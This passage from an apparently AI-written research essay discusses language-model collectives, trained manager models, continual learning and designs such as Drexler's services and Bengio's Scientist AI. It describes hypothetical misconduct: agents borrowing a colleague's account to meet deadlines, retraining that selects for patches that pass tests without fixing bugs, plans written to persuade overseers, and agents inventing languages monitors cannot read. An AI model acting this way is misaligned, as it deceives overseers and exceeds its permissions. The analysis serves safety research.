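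With process-based training, an overseer reads and scores each plan from the manager of the bug-fixing project before anyone acts on it. A plan to borrow a colleague's account gets a low score, even if it would have worked. With the strongest form of outcome-based training, the scaffold carries out every plan, and the reward is the number of bugs fixed by June. Borrowing the account then raises the reward whenever nobody notices.

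Process-based training, like preference tuning, rewards approval, so the manager would not be a pure imitator. The commenter also pointed out that if the overseer discusses a plan with many people before scoring it, the plan can influence the discussion. A manager could learn to write plans that are persuasive in such discussions.

Christiano also doubted that banning reinforcement learning would be useful. A system that plans against a learned model, predicts which actions will earn a high reward, or repeatedly keeps its best attempts and imitates them can exploit errors in much the same way. A ban would have to cover how people use models as well as how they train them. His argument supports a central concern about collectives, because a scaffold can do all of these things with copies that have never received a reward.

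### The Conductor

Developers have since trained managers directly on results. In *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters to direct other language models, most of them much larger. The team worked mainly at Sakana AI, a Japanese company.

For each question, the Conductor writes a workflow of up to five steps. Each step names a worker, gives it an instruction in ordinary language and lists which earlier answers it may read. The last worker's output is the final answer. For a programming problem about counting certain parts of an array, the Conductor assigned one worker to develop an efficient algorithm, then assigned a second worker to implement it in Python with access to the first worker's answer.

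The reward depends almost entirely on that answer. The Conductor gets 1 if the answer is correct, 0.5 if it is wrong and 0 if software can't read the workflow. During training, it wrote 64 different workflows for each question. The training method compares each reward r with the others for the same question:

A = (r − mean of the 64 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 64 rewards).

Training makes workflows with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If 16 workflows gave a correct answer and 48 gave a wrong one, the mean would be 0.625 and the standard deviation about 0.22. Each successful workflow would get an A of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training would then make the instructions in the successful workflows more common, regardless of why those workflows succeeded.

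Training used 960 problems in mathematics, programming and general reasoning, and took 200 rounds of four questions each. The seven workers included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Nielsen and colleagues compared the Conductor with single workers both when the workers could reason at length and when they were limited to minimal reasoning and 4,096 tokens per answer.

| Test | Conductor, long reasoning | Best single worker, long reasoning | Conductor, short reasoning | Best single worker, short reasoning |
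|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 93.3% | 90.8% | 66.7% | 46.7% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 87.5% | 84.8% | 81.3% | 75.3% |
| Programming tasks (BigCodeBench) | 37.9% | 37.5% | 37.8% | 35.8% |

The Conductor beat every individual worker, but its advantage was small when the workers could reason for longer. Its lead on the 30-question mathematics test was then 2.5 percentage points, or less than one question, although the researchers averaged over repeated runs. With short reasoning, it led by six questions. This suggests that much of the Conductor's value came from splitting work into several steps that the workers could otherwise have done in one long chain of thought. Its workflows averaged three steps, so it also used more calls than a single attempt. It still did better than workers that revised their own answers up to five times, and most of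 the other multi-agent methods compared cost more.

The instructions themselves seem to matter. A Conductor with 3 billion parameters learned to choose the same three workers as the larger one, in the same proportions, but scored lower on programming. Nielsen and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger model's better instructions. Early in training, the Conductor gave workers sensible subtasks but didn't ask them to check anything. Later it learned to use planners and verifiers, and to assign more steps to programming problems than to factual questions.

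The researchers also trained a version that could select itself as a worker. It read its team's answer and either accepted it or wrote a new workflow. This raised the programming score from 37.8% to 40.0% and the science score by two questions out of 198, but left the mathematics score unchanged. Sakana AI's web page of the same title describes the research as part of the basis for Fugu, the company's multi-agent system.

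None of these results test imitation-trained models separately, because most of the workers had outcome-based training or had learned from models that did. With only open models as workers, a further-trained Conductor beat Claude Sonnet 4 by almost 10% under the short-reasoning condition. But those workers included DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which had learned from the outputs of an outcome-trained model.

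The reward carried little information. Training produced 51,200 workflows, each with one of three possible rewards, so the rewards contained at most about 81,000 bits, or 10 kilobytes, in total. Nearly everything the Conductor knew about planning and writing instructions must have come from its earlier training. Training on the reward mostly changed which of its existing habits it used. This is mildly reassuring about where its abilities came from, but less reassuring about its behaviour, because a small amount of selection can make a rare habit common.

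### The puppeteer

In *Multi-Agent Collaboration via Evolving Orchestration* (Dang, Qian and colleagues, 2025), the manager, called a "puppeteer", only picks which agent acts next and doesn't write instructions. It makes this choice at each step, based on the state of the task. Each agent combines a model with a way of working, such as criticising or summarising, and with tools such as web search or a program that runs code.

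The reward combines the quality of the final answer, r, with a charge for computation. The cost of step t is

C_t = F · log(1 + t/φ),

where F reflects how much computation the step uses and φ is the maximum number of steps. The last step earns r − λC_T, with λ set to 0.1. Each earlier step earns 0.99 times the value of the next one, minus its own charge. The manager therefore learns to get good answers and to stop early.

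One experiment is more informative about managers than the Conductor's main results, because every worker ran on the same small model, Llama-3.1-8B, and only the manager learned. Scores range from 0 to 1.

| Task | One model alone | Puppeteer before training | Puppeteer after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with large numbers | 0.000 | 0.247 | 0.480 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 0.525 | 0.450 | 0.520 |
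| Writing software | 0.462 | 0.698 | 0.725 |
| Sentences linking unrelated concepts | 0.699 | 0.632 | 0.734 |
| Average | 0.421 | 0.507 | 0.615 |

Training the manager raised the average by about 0.11, even though the workers stayed the same. The untrained team's improvement over a single model is harder to interpret. Being able to run code gives a small model a large advantage at arithmetic, and the trained team did no better than a single model on the multiple-choice questions. The manager was also much larger than its workers. It started from a 70-billion-parameter model that Nvidia had trained to score answers, so it may have contributed judgement the workers lacked.

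Training the manager helped much less when the workers were a mixture of small models. The average score rose only from 0.627 to 0.632, and the scores for arithmetic and software fell. Before training, the mixed team was already about as good as the team of identical workers was after training, so choosing diverse workers was a reasonable substitute for training the manager, at least on these tasks.

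### Imitators under a trained manager

Both projects show that a collective's manager can learn from results while its workers stay fixed. If the workers were base models, each would meet the definition of an imitation-trained model, but part of the collective would still have been trained on outcomes. The manager would pass both tests for lasting goal-directed optimization, because rewards would determine what it learned and the changes would stay in its weights.

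| Manager | How it decides what happens next | What a person can read |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed program | Rules that a developer wrote | All the rules |
| Imitation-trained model with a written goal | Predicts what a human planner would write | The goal, plans and messages |
| Model trained on results | Uses whatever led to rewards in training | The messages, but not why they work |

How dangerous a manager is depends on what it can do and what it is rewarded for. The puppeteer can only choose which worker acts next, and each step lowers its reward. The Conductor can write any instruction, but only to workers answering exam-style questions. Neither result suggests that these managers seek access or resources, and their rewards give them little reason to.

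A manager rewarded for a real company's profits would be different, even if its workers were pure imitators. A prompt describing a ruthless founder might produce more profitable plans than one describing a careful accountant, and training would then make the manager use that prompt more often. The workers would only emulate the character they were given, but the manager would have chosen that character for its results. People could spot the problem by reading the prompt, but this would be harder if the manager had learned to use a harmless-looking phrase that produced the same behaviour.

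The Conductor splits tasks into steps that people can understand, as Christiano expected in his argument with Habryka, and it learned to do so through the end-to-end training that Habryka expected. Reading its workflows would probably reveal a crude plan to gain access, but may not reveal a gradual shift towards instructions that exploit a weakness in the evaluator.

### Testing what a collective does

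A developer could ask the model in the bug-fixing project whether it would borrow a colleague's account to meet a deadline. An imitation-trained model would say no, because that is what people usually answer. During the project, however, its prompt is the record of a late project with many refusals, and it writes what people do next in such records. Human text contains both the good answers and the bad conduct, so the model's answer is weak evidence of how it will act. Changing the heading of the plan from "head of engineering" to "compliance officer" might greatly change its conduct while barely changing its answer.

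A more informative experiment would run the whole planning loop with different models in each role. Researchers would give every collective the same goal and tools, include a way to gain access the task doesn't require, and count how often each collective used it.

| Manager | Workers | What a high rate of unneeded access would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed program | Base models | Workers copy such steps from human text |
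| Base model with a written goal | Base models | Planning towards a goal is enough |
| Trained on results | Base models | Training the manager is enough |
| Base model with a written goal | Trained on results | The workers' training may be responsible |

The most useful comparisons change one role at a time. If the rate is low with a fixed program and high with a base-model manager, the written goal and the loop are probably the cause. A high rate in the last row would mean little unless the rate in the second row was low. The researchers would also need a baseline from human managers in the same position, because an imitator that takes unneeded access as often as people do has only copied them.

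If a collective took unneeded access in 1% of projects, the experiment would need about 300 projects for a 95% chance of seeing this at least once, and far more to distinguish a 1% rate from a 2% rate. The projects would also have to be long enough to include repeated refusals, because a collective that meets no obstacles has little reason to look for workarounds.

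## Keeping what the collective learns: notes and retraining

Copies of a language model start every job with the same weights. A collective that runs for years therefore improves only if a developer retrains the model or something around the copies changes, such as their notes, tools or scaffold.

Developers already use both notes and retraining. Coding agents read files of advice saved from earlier sessions. SICA, an agent that edits its own code in response to benchmark results, raised its score on a bug-fixing test from 17% to 53%. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, trains its Composer model by reinforcement learning on data from real use, as often as every five hours. SICA and Composer both use measured results to decide which changes to keep. It is much less clear whether a collective of imitators could accumulate knowledge without selecting changes this way.

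### Copying a learner without its learning

Byrnes argued in March 2026 that imitating someone who can keep learning can't give a model that ability. His usual examples of systems that have it are AlphaZero and the deep Q-network, a program that learned to play Atari games in 2013. Each has one rule for choosing the next move and another that permanently changes its weights to improve later moves. They keep improving for as long as they run, without an expert to copy.

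Suppose a transformer is trained to predict the moves of a deep Q-network as that network learns Atari's Breakout over a million rounds. A developer then freezes the transformer's weights and lets it play. Byrnes expects it to play about as well as the best play in its training data, but not to keep improving as the Q-network would have. Improving further would require computing, in temporary calculations alone, what millions of further changes to another network's weights would have produced. An ideal predictor with unlimited computing power could do this by considering every possible program, including the Q-network's own training code, but a transformer is limited to what its layers can represent. Byrnes thinks that ten thousand passes of written reasoning wouldn't change the conclusion.

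He makes an exception for short periods, because transformers can imitate a few weight updates within their context. He also thinks a language model can imitate a man called Joe as he is today, or as he would be after a month of studying category theory, a branch of mathematics. But he doubts it can imitate how Joe learned during that month well enough to learn a field nobody has written about.

Some researchers have trained transformers on records of other programs learning, but the results are hard to interpret. A commenter cited a paper in which the imitator improved much faster than the program it had learned from. Byrnes replied that the imitator had probably also seen later records, in which the program already played well. He compared it to someone who watches a friend take 20 tries to beat a video game opponent, then needs only two. The watcher has learned how to beat that opponent,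 which is different from learning how to learn. A better test would end the training records while the original program was still improving, then check whether the imitator passed that program's best score.

One commenter reported that a recurrent network learned to imitate 50 steps of a rule for choosing between gambling machines, and continued to learn correctly up to step 100. That rule only has to track how often each machine has been tried and how well it paid, so the result is weak evidence about whether a network can imitate changes to a large network's weights.

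### An hour each to invent linear algebra

Notes might make up for fixed weights. Another commenter thought that competent adults who could remember only the last hour might still invent almost anything if they took notes obsessively and kept improving their methods. Byrnes replied by imagining a relay of workers from a century before linear algebra existed who must invent the whole subject. Each works for an hour, leaves notes for the others and is then fired.

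He thinks the project is doomed however many people join it. Linear algebra has many concepts, such as matrices, bases, determinants and eigenvectors, that make sense mainly in terms of each other. A newcomer needs weeks to learn them well enough to add anything, so nobody gets that far within the hour. Ought's relay was an easier test in this respect, because its programmers worked with concepts they already knew.

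Byrnes proposes training a language model on text with linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, removed. The model would then get textbooks on the subject in its context and answer questions that the books don't answer directly. He predicts that it would fail. Understanding eigenvectors requires some grasp of matrix multiplication, which requires some grasp of matrices, and a single pass may run out of layers before it reaches the end of that chain. He thinks the model's own notes wouldn't help, because they are more text for the same network to read. When a person takes notes, her brain changes as she writes, so she can understand them later.

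A commenter who disagreed pointed out that written reasoning lets results from the last layer return to the first. The model could work out what a matrix is, write a short explanation suited to its own early layers, and build on that. The software also keeps a *cache*, which stores the network's intermediate results for earlier text for later passes to use. A richer cache could affect the model's next token in much the same way as changed weights.

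Byrnes answered that no explanation could be good enough, since each new pass would still have to understand it from scratch. Neither side can calculate who is right, because nobody knows how many steps it takes to understand a matrix. But the commenter conceded that current models are bad at this kind of learning, and doubted that pretraining would teach them to do it. He expected reinforcement learning to help by rewarding explanations that prove useful later. That might solve the problem for language models in general, but not for a collective of models trained only by imitation.

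Nobody had run the linear-algebra experiment when Byrnes proposed it. A smaller version might use Talkie, a language model trained without modern data. Researchers could put a textbook on a later discovery in one copy's context, train another copy on the same textbook, and give both the same new problems. If the retrained copy did much better, that would support Byrnes's view that understanding has to be in the weights.

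A collective may not need concepts as new as these to have a large effect. The same commenter argued that AI research already has well-developed ideas from statistics, machine learning and performance engineering, and that many easy improvements remain. Copies might then automate the whole field without learning anything as deep as linear algebra. This seems a good reply to the claim that fixed weights would hold back AI research. It is less helpful to anyone who wants to stay with imitation, because automated AI research would likely produce a better learning algorithm, which may not be based on imitation.

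### Centuries in a sealed box

Byrnes imagines a sealed box where millions of copies run in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, with no human help or new text from outside. He asks what would have to happen inside the box for them to match the progress that humans made with nobody to copy.

The copies would have to store their new ideas and have some way of choosing which ones to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, some mistakes would get through. Retraining would make the next model more confident in those mistakes, and that model would build further ideas on them. Byrnes expects a billion repetitions of this to end in nonsense. He concludes that the choice must depend on consequences, such as whether a plan worked. Over centuries, ideas selected this way would replace human text as the main influence on the model, and the mildness it learned from people would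 disappear.

The share of human text in the training data can shrink quickly. If each retraining adds new text equal to a tenth of the existing total, human text makes up less than 1% after 50 rounds. Its influence may fade more slowly, because the copies write the new text with habits they learned from the old.

One reply to the argument about mistakes is that random errors should mostly cancel out, and that a later model may be better at noticing systematic ones. A commenter suggested that there might be a level of good sense above which a model keeps correcting itself. A simple model shows how both sides could be right. Let x be the share of the copies' library that is wrong. Suppose each round makes a further share a of the library wrong, and the copies find a share d(1 − x) of the existing errors, since they are worse at finding errors when more of what they believe is wrong. The change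 in x per round is then

a − d · x(1 − x).

The largest possible value of x(1 − x) is ¼, so errors can level off only if a is at most d/4. With d = 10% and a = 2%, a library that starts with no errors settles at about 28% wrong. Raising a to 3% makes errors accumulate until the library is worthless. A small difference in judgement could therefore determine whether the box makes progress, and nobody has measured these rates for a real collective.

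Another commenter pointed out that people learn a great deal from observations that surprise them. Learning this way seems to be neither imitation nor a search for whatever gets a reward. Byrnes agrees that prediction can correct beliefs, but says it isn't a way to learn what to do in an unfamiliar field.

This reply weakens his conclusion for part of science. Copies could keep a theory because it predicts measurements well, and a developer could train the next model to predict those measurements. The copies would still be choosing the theory by a result, but gaining resources wouldn't make its predictions more accurate. The model would no longer be imitation-trained in the strict sense, because instrument readings aren't human-made text. Something would also have to decide which experiments to run, and that choice is closer to what worries Byrnes.

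Mathematics is another narrow test. A proof checker can keep false theorems out of the library without rewarding the copies for gaining access to anything, though it can't identify which definitions will be fruitful. Byrnes discounts systems that rely on a checker, because humans did mathematics for centuries without one, but a collective doesn't have to work as humans did.

### Groups that build on their own discoveries

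Experiments on cumulative innovation test a much smaller version of the box. In *Collective Innovation in Groups of Large Language Models*, Nisioti, Risi and colleagues (2024) used Little Alchemy 2, a game with 720 items. Players start with air, earth, fire and water, and combine two items to make a third, such as steam from fire and water.

The main experiments used the preference-tuned GPT-3.5 turbo. Over 200 turns, a single copy discovered about as many items as a program that combined items at random. The researchers then formed groups of six copies. Each copy's prompt listed the combinations its neighbours had tried and whether they had worked. In some groups, all six copies were neighbours. In others, the copies worked in pairs and sometimes visited another pair for 50 turns.

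The copies were slow to use what their neighbours had found, and fell further behind as discoveries accumulated. When information passed only through the prompts, how the group was connected made no difference. The researchers then made the software add each new item directly to the neighbours' inventories. Groups now did better than a single copy, and the changing pairs outperformed the fully connected groups. Nisioti and colleagues explain that a group that shares everything tends to follow one path, whereas separate pairs explore several. Making wool, for example, requires both scissors and a sheep, which lie at the ends of different paths.

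The scaffold therefore did the part of cultural learning that the copies did badly. The copies also saw immediately whether each combination worked in the game, so the experiment doesn't show that they can decide for themselves which ideas to keep.

A separate test came closer to withholding a field from training. The researchers gave single copies a few items and asked them to make another specific item, then repeated the test with every item's name replaced by five random characters. The success rate fell from 90% to 50% for GPT-3.5 and from 54% to 23% for Llama 2, an open model, so much of their skill came from knowing what the words meant. This fits Byrnes's view, though both models are several generations old, and random names also remove clues that a good textbook would provide.

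Newer experiments are more encouraging. *TerraLingua* (2026) describes populations of language-model agents that made new artifacts, extended earlier ones and formed institutions. They did so when pressure from the environment, limits on the agents' thinking and a shared store of artifacts reinforced each other. Otherwise, the societies collapsed or stopped building on earlier work. A shared memory was therefore not enough by itself, which partly supports Byrnes's demand for a test of consequences.

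*GlossoGen* (2026) reports that agents developed new languages and passed some on to new agents, including agents that couldn't have constructed a language alone. This is probably the best evidence here against a strict version of Byrnes's view, since the new agents learned conventions that others had just invented. But such a language is much shallower than linear algebra, and neither experiment was specifically about imitation-trained models.

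The result also weakens the case for relying on readable notes. *GlossoGen* warns that agents could develop a language that people can't monitor. Only strong enough models could develop one, but weaker models could learn it, so one strong model might change how a whole collective writes its notes.

### Would occasional retraining be enough?

Cole Wyeth, an AI alignment researcher, has long argued that a fixed model with a long context can't replace continual learning. But he says that taking this view at face value has made his predictions worse. He now leans towards thinking that small changes would be enough, such as occasionally fine-tuning a model or distilling its own reasoning back into it.

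Wyeth also thinks imitation can include learning, because people learn and a good enough imitation of a person should too. He imagines a system whose weights, or some equally rich internal state, change as it works, the way a person's understanding would. It would still be trained only to match what people do. He accepts that it would need a very good learning algorithm to start with.

Byrnes tested this idea with a thought experiment in which a developer trains AlphaZero to a chess rating of 2500, trains a transformer on the whole history of that improvement, and asks the transformer to continue improving to 3500 with fixed weights. Wyeth agreed that this would fail but thought a future imitator could succeed if it had a chess simulator and played about as many games as AlphaZero. Byrnes would call a system with AlphaZero's learning rule in its code a reconstruction of AlphaZero rather than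 an imitation.

Part of this disagreement is about words, but the learning rule affects safety. Byrnes imagines an agent that learns Pac-Man from people who are kind to the ghosts. If the agent then improves by maximising its score, it will soon stop being kind to them. An imitator that keeps learning has the same problem if its learning rule favours results. Wyeth's proposal avoids this only if each update still moves the model toward what the person would have done.

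Byrnes also asked why anyone would need a more elaborate plan if such an imitator existed. A developer could run a million copies of Joe at 100 times human speed and give them the problem. Wyeth agreed that this would be powerful for short periods. But nobody has lived for 1,000 years, so it isn't clear what a faithful imitation of Joe would do after that long. A collective of excellent imitators would therefore eventually face situations that its training text doesn't cover, even if it were never trained with rewards.

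### When imitation becomes reinforcement learning

The simplest way to retrain a collective is to collect its successes and train the next model to imitate them. In STaR, a method that Eric Zelikman and colleagues published in 2022, a model writes out its reasoning and an answer to each question. If the answer is wrong, the developer gives the model the correct one, and the model tries to write reasoning that leads to it. The developer then fine-tunes the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers and repeats the process. Methods that alternate between finding good outputs and imitating them are often called *expert iteration*.

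Each update in such a method is ordinary next-token prediction, but the result is the same as reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Suppose the model writes N patches for a bug x, and R(yᵢ) is 1 if patch yᵢ passes the tests and 0 otherwise. Averaged over these patches, the simplest outcome-based step, called a policy-gradient step, is

(1/N) · Σ R(yᵢ) · ∇ log p(yᵢ | x).

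The failed patches contribute nothing to the sum. If m patches pass, the step equals

(m/N) · [(1/m) · Σ ∇ log p(y | x)], summed over the m passing patches.

The expression in square brackets is an imitation step on the patches that passed, so the two methods move the weights in the same direction. They differ only in step size, which the developer can adjust.

This match is exact for one bug and one step on fresh samples. With many bugs, the factor m/N makes the policy gradient give more weight to bugs that the model already fixes often. A developer who instead keeps the same number of passing patches for every bug gives them equal weight. This raises the average logarithm of the success rate, because

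∇ log P(pass | x) = E[∇ log p(y | x), given that y passes].

If the developer takes many steps on the same patches, the later steps use samples from an outdated version of the model, so the match is only approximate.

Retraining a model on its patches that pass the tests can teach it to cheat without anyone noticing. Suppose 20% of its patches for easy bugs fix the bug and 1% pass the tests without fixing it. About 5% of the passing patches are then cheats. For hard bugs, suppose 1% of patches are real fixes and 1% are cheats. Half of the training examples from hard bugs then teach the model to cheat, although it rarely cheated before.

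Repeated retraining compounds small advantages. Suppose 2% of a collective's projects use an improper workaround, such as borrowing a colleague's account. These projects succeed 60% of the time and the others 30%. If each new model perfectly imitates the successful projects of the last one, the odds of a workaround double every round. The share of projects using it rises to about 4% after one round, 57% after six and 95% after ten. Without retraining, the share would stay at 2%.

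### Retraining on everything

A developer can avoid this filter by training the next model on everything the collective wrote. One method generates conversations about a set of documents, then uses them to train a compact cache until the model responds as if the full documents were in its context. Sakana AI built a system where a second network reads a document and immediately produces a small set of changes to the model's weights. Neither method needs to reward the model for succeeding at a task, so both could move a collective's notes into longer-lasting memory without adding selection.

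However, they would also store the mistakes and preserve any selection that had already happened. If a collective tests a thousand patches and saves only the best one, a model trained on every patch the collective saved has learned from filtered data, even if the developer discards nothing.

Lee and colleagues compared training a model on all the steps in records of evolutionary search with training it only on the steps that raised the score. The records came from a very large Qwen model, and about 39% of the steps raised the score, 19% left it unchanged and 41% lowered it. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small model that had already had further training, in each of the two ways. They then used it to search for solutions to three mathematical problems.

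| Training | Erdős overlap problem (lower is better) | Second problem (lower is better) | Third problem (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4036 | 1.5177 | 0.8980 |
| Improvements only | 0.3812 | 1.5154 | 0.9001 |
| All steps | 0.4921 | 1.5186 | 0.8789 |

Training on all the steps made the model worse on all three problems than it had been before training. This result comes from only one small model, and imitating a much larger model's search is easier than learning from its own. Still, developers who see results like these will have a strong reason to filter the steps they train on.

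Filtered experience also seems to carry over between tasks. When Lee and colleagues increased the number of training tasks from 15 to 355, performance on new tasks rose by 14.1% on average. On one programming problem, the original model kept using the same strategy, while the trained model combined methods from recommender systems and numerical optimization. A collective could therefore gain a good deal by keeping what it learns in different fields, but the gain in this experiment came from outcome-based training.

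### Rewarding each step

Process-based reinforcement learning, which rewards the steps that an overseer approves of, is a compromise.

| Retraining method | What decides what the model learns | Rewarded for |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered distillation | Whatever the collective wrote | Nothing new |
| Filtered distillation | Test results | Success |
| Feedback on each step | An overseer's judgement | Approval |

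Christiano considers process-based feedback about as safe as imitation. He expects it to avoid the odd artifacts that pure imitation introduces when a model distils a collective's work, and he guessed that it would cut the chance of the method being hopelessly uncompetitive by perhaps 30%. He would rather use this feedback with a small model than imitation with a large one, but said he would quickly change his mind if process-based training turned out to increase the risk of deceptive alignment at the same level of ability.

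One commenter mildly disagreed. He thought changing the objective was more likely to cause problems than making an imitator larger, but he didn't expect serious problems from either.

Byrnes raises a more general difficulty with the suggestion that developers could keep a continually learning model kind by regularly retraining its character. He argues that this works today because the model has learned from human text that people who promise to be honest usually go on to be honest. The further its weights drift from that training, the less reason there is to expect the pattern to hold. A fixed judge wouldn't drift, but strong training against it would produce outputs that fool it, and weak training might not undo the model's drift.

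Christiano's comparison seems reasonable for a few rounds of training with an overseer who understands the work. An imitator writes misleading steps about as often as people do, and a little training on approval might not change that rate much. The comparison is harder to accept for a collective that retrains itself hundreds of times, because any step that wrongly impresses the overseer becomes more common. If the overseers are copies of the model, they may share the mistake.

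### Staying close to the imitator

Developers often limit reinforcement learning by penalising the trained model for moving away from the original imitator. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also measures how far best-of-n sampling moves a model's outputs. A collective that retrains itself would have to measure its distance from the original imitator, because small changes in each round are easy to miss. In the example of improper workarounds, no single round changes that choice by more than about 0.06 nats, but after ten rounds the total distance from the original is about 3.5 nats, roughly the same as keeping the best of 100 samples.

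Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell argued in 2024 that this penalty can fail even when the developer measures it correctly. It is meant to enforce the rule "don't do anything I wouldn't do". But the developer can only measure the distance from a model that predicts a trusted person, not from the person, and the predictor is uncertain about situations that weren't in its training data.

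The argument treats the predictor m as a weighted average of hypotheses about how the person behaves. If hypothesis h has weight w, then m gives every sequence of actions at least w times the probability that h gives it. A system that behaves exactly as h predicts therefore has a divergence from m of at most

log(1/w).

This limit doesn't grow with the number of actions. If w is one in a million, the system needs at most 13.8 nats to follow h through an entire project, whether the project takes ten actions or ten million.

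One such hypothesis might be that an engineer works normally until something unprecedented happens, then does whatever gets the highest score. The real engineer might never do this, but the predictor can't rule it out from her past work, which contains no unprecedented situations. A system trained by reinforcement learning could bring about such a situation, then pursue the score with little further penalty.

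Real language models only approximate this ideal predictor. Cohen and colleagues said that current systems were too weak to show the failure exactly as the theory describes, but fine-tuning a language model with reinforcement learning gave them some evidence that it matters in practice. They proposed a stricter rule, "don't do anything I mightn't do", which would also exclude actions that the person possibly wouldn't take. That would be safer in unfamiliar situations, but research consists largely of these, so the rule might often stop a collective just as it reached something new.

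## Designs meant to keep the collective non-agentic

Developers who are already training a model on results can restrain it by penalizing it for moving away from a trusted imitator. Other proposals intervene earlier by designing the collective so that its most capable parts never have a broad goal to pursue.

### Many services instead of one agent

Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed such an arrangement in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He noted that developers mostly build AI for particular tasks, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, and that developing AI is itself a set of such tasks. He imagined a growing collection of *services*, each of which receives a job with a limited budget, delivers a result and stops. Once services can do AI research, they can build whatever new service people ask for. The collection could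 then do almost anything at a superhuman level, although no system in it would need goals beyond its current job.

In the bug-fixing project, one service might locate faults, another might write patches, and a third might test them. If the patches are poor in some programming language, a development service trains a better patch writer, so the collective improves without any agent rewriting itself.

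Drexler would restrict the jobs models do rather than how they are trained. A model trained on test results to write software patches might learn to cheat on the tests, but it would have little use for administrator access if every job ended after one patch. This protection is weaker for a task such as running a company, which lasts for years and doesn't come with a list of subtasks. Someone also has to connect the separate AI services, and a person in that role may become the slowest part of the collective. Using a model instead would bring back the risks of a manager with a goal.

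In a 2023 essay, *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler applied similar ideas to language models. He assigned different models to three jobs that a single agent would combine: proposing alternative plans, evaluating them, and carrying out the chosen plan in limited steps that people can monitor. This separation helps less if the models share blind spots, as copies of one imitation-trained model do, or if developers reward the proposers for winning approval.

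Drexler's collective still chooses plans by their predicted effects, so it contains goal-directed optimization. Like supporters of readable scaffolds, he wants that optimization to be visible, but he also divides power among the collective's parts.

### A scientist that doesn't act

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his collaborators want the most capable part of a system to have no goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025), they proposed *Scientist AI*, which would explain the world without trying to change it.

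They think dangerous agency requires intelligence, goal-directedness and *affordances*, which are the actions available to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but has no affordances. A system is goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier that learns only to give accurate probabilities has no preference between outcomes, but it gains one if its developer gives one class twice the weight of another.

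By this definition a base model isn't goal-directed, though Bengio and colleagues note that a scaffold can use it in a goal-directed way. They also object that imitators are hard to trust. Prompting a model to make only true statements doesn't guarantee that it will, because it imitates people, who sometimes lie or make mistakes even when given that instruction.

Scientist AI, the 2025 design by Bengio and colleagues, has two parts. A *world model* generates theories about what caused the data, and an *inference machine* uses them to estimate the probability of any answer to any question. Given the data and the starting assumptions, each question has one correct probability, so a perfectly trained system cannot choose an answer for its effects. More computing power should bring a real system closer to that probability. Bengio and colleagues therefore expect Scientist AI to become safer as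 computing power increases, whereas they expect agents to become more dangerous.

### Learning what is true from what people wrote

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, developed the design further. Its central part, the *Predictor*, takes a context x and a statement y and returns a probability Q(y | x). Training moves this towards the Bayesian posterior,

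P_n(y | x) = P₀(y | x, D_n),

where P₀ is the probability before seeing any data and D_n is a fixed set of n observations.

Software would first rewrite the training data so that measurements, proofs and program outputs appear as facts, and nearly everything else appears as a record that someone said something. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a company that calls its product safe. The data would record that the company said this on a particular date, and the Predictor would have to infer separately whether the product is safe. A second model, the *Explainer*, proposes statements that might account for such records. For each recorded claim, one of the proposed statements must be that the claim is true.

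Suppose a new remedy has a 20% chance of working, and ninety websites repeat its maker's claim that it does. An imitator would usually write that the remedy works. If the maker would have made the claim whether or not it was true, the Predictor's estimate should stay at 20%. Now suppose a trial of the remedy succeeds, and such trials succeed for 80% of remedies that work and 5% of those that don't. The Predictor's estimate should then rise to 80%.

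The Predictor learns to estimate whether statements are true rather than to reproduce them, so it is not an imitation-trained model. But Bengio and colleagues point out that a user could still get ordinary text prediction from it by asking how likely each possible next token is. A user who asked in this way what a determined engineer would write next would be using the Predictor to imitate that engineer.

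The 2026 paper specifies what the data-rewriting software must do but gives no finished algorithm, and it doesn't test a working Predictor. It offers only informal arguments that the Predictor will interpret factual statements correctly, even in fields with few direct measurements.

### Training that ignores consequences

The Predictor may forecast the consequences of its own answers, but its training must not reward it for those consequences. Suppose it forecasts whether a bank will fail. Publishing a 90% chance of failure might cause withdrawals that ruin the bank, while publishing a 5% chance might reassure customers and save it. If developers kept whichever version had the best record after release, they could select a Predictor that makes the world easier to predict.

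*Consequence-invariant* training is meant to prevent this. The Predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and developers may not choose between saved versions based on what happened after release. They may add later events to the data for a new training run, but only as ordinary observations to explain.

The formal version relabels possible futures that were equally likely beforehand, such as a future coin landing heads or tails. If J is the training loss and σ is any relabelling that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, then training must satisfy

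J(σQ) = J(Q),

and its updates must treat Q and σQ alike. A training process that favoured a Predictor for bringing about heads would fail this test, because swapping the labels would change which Predictor it favoured.

The test can't detect every preference. Bengio and colleagues describe a number that moves up or down at random, where the published forecasts influence its direction. A Predictor that treats up and down symmetrically can't push the number towards 10 from both sides, because it would have to treat −10 the same way. But it could push the number towards 0, because swapping up and down leaves 0 unchanged.

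For the bank, more than one forecast may come true once published. A forecast q is consistent if

q = Q(y | x, do(publish q)),

where "do" means that the system actually publishes it. If both 5% and 90% satisfy this equation, the software around the Predictor has to pick one, using criteria that people can audit. It might pick the forecast with the lower probability of harm. That is a choice by predicted outcome, but it happens in the scaffold, where people can see it.

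### The guardrail

In the full design, the scaffold receives a goal, makes plans and proposes actions. People specify a harmful event H, and the Predictor acts as a guardrail by estimating how much each proposal would raise the chance of H. The scaffold withholds a proposal when

logit Q(H | release) − logit Q(H | withhold) ≥ α,

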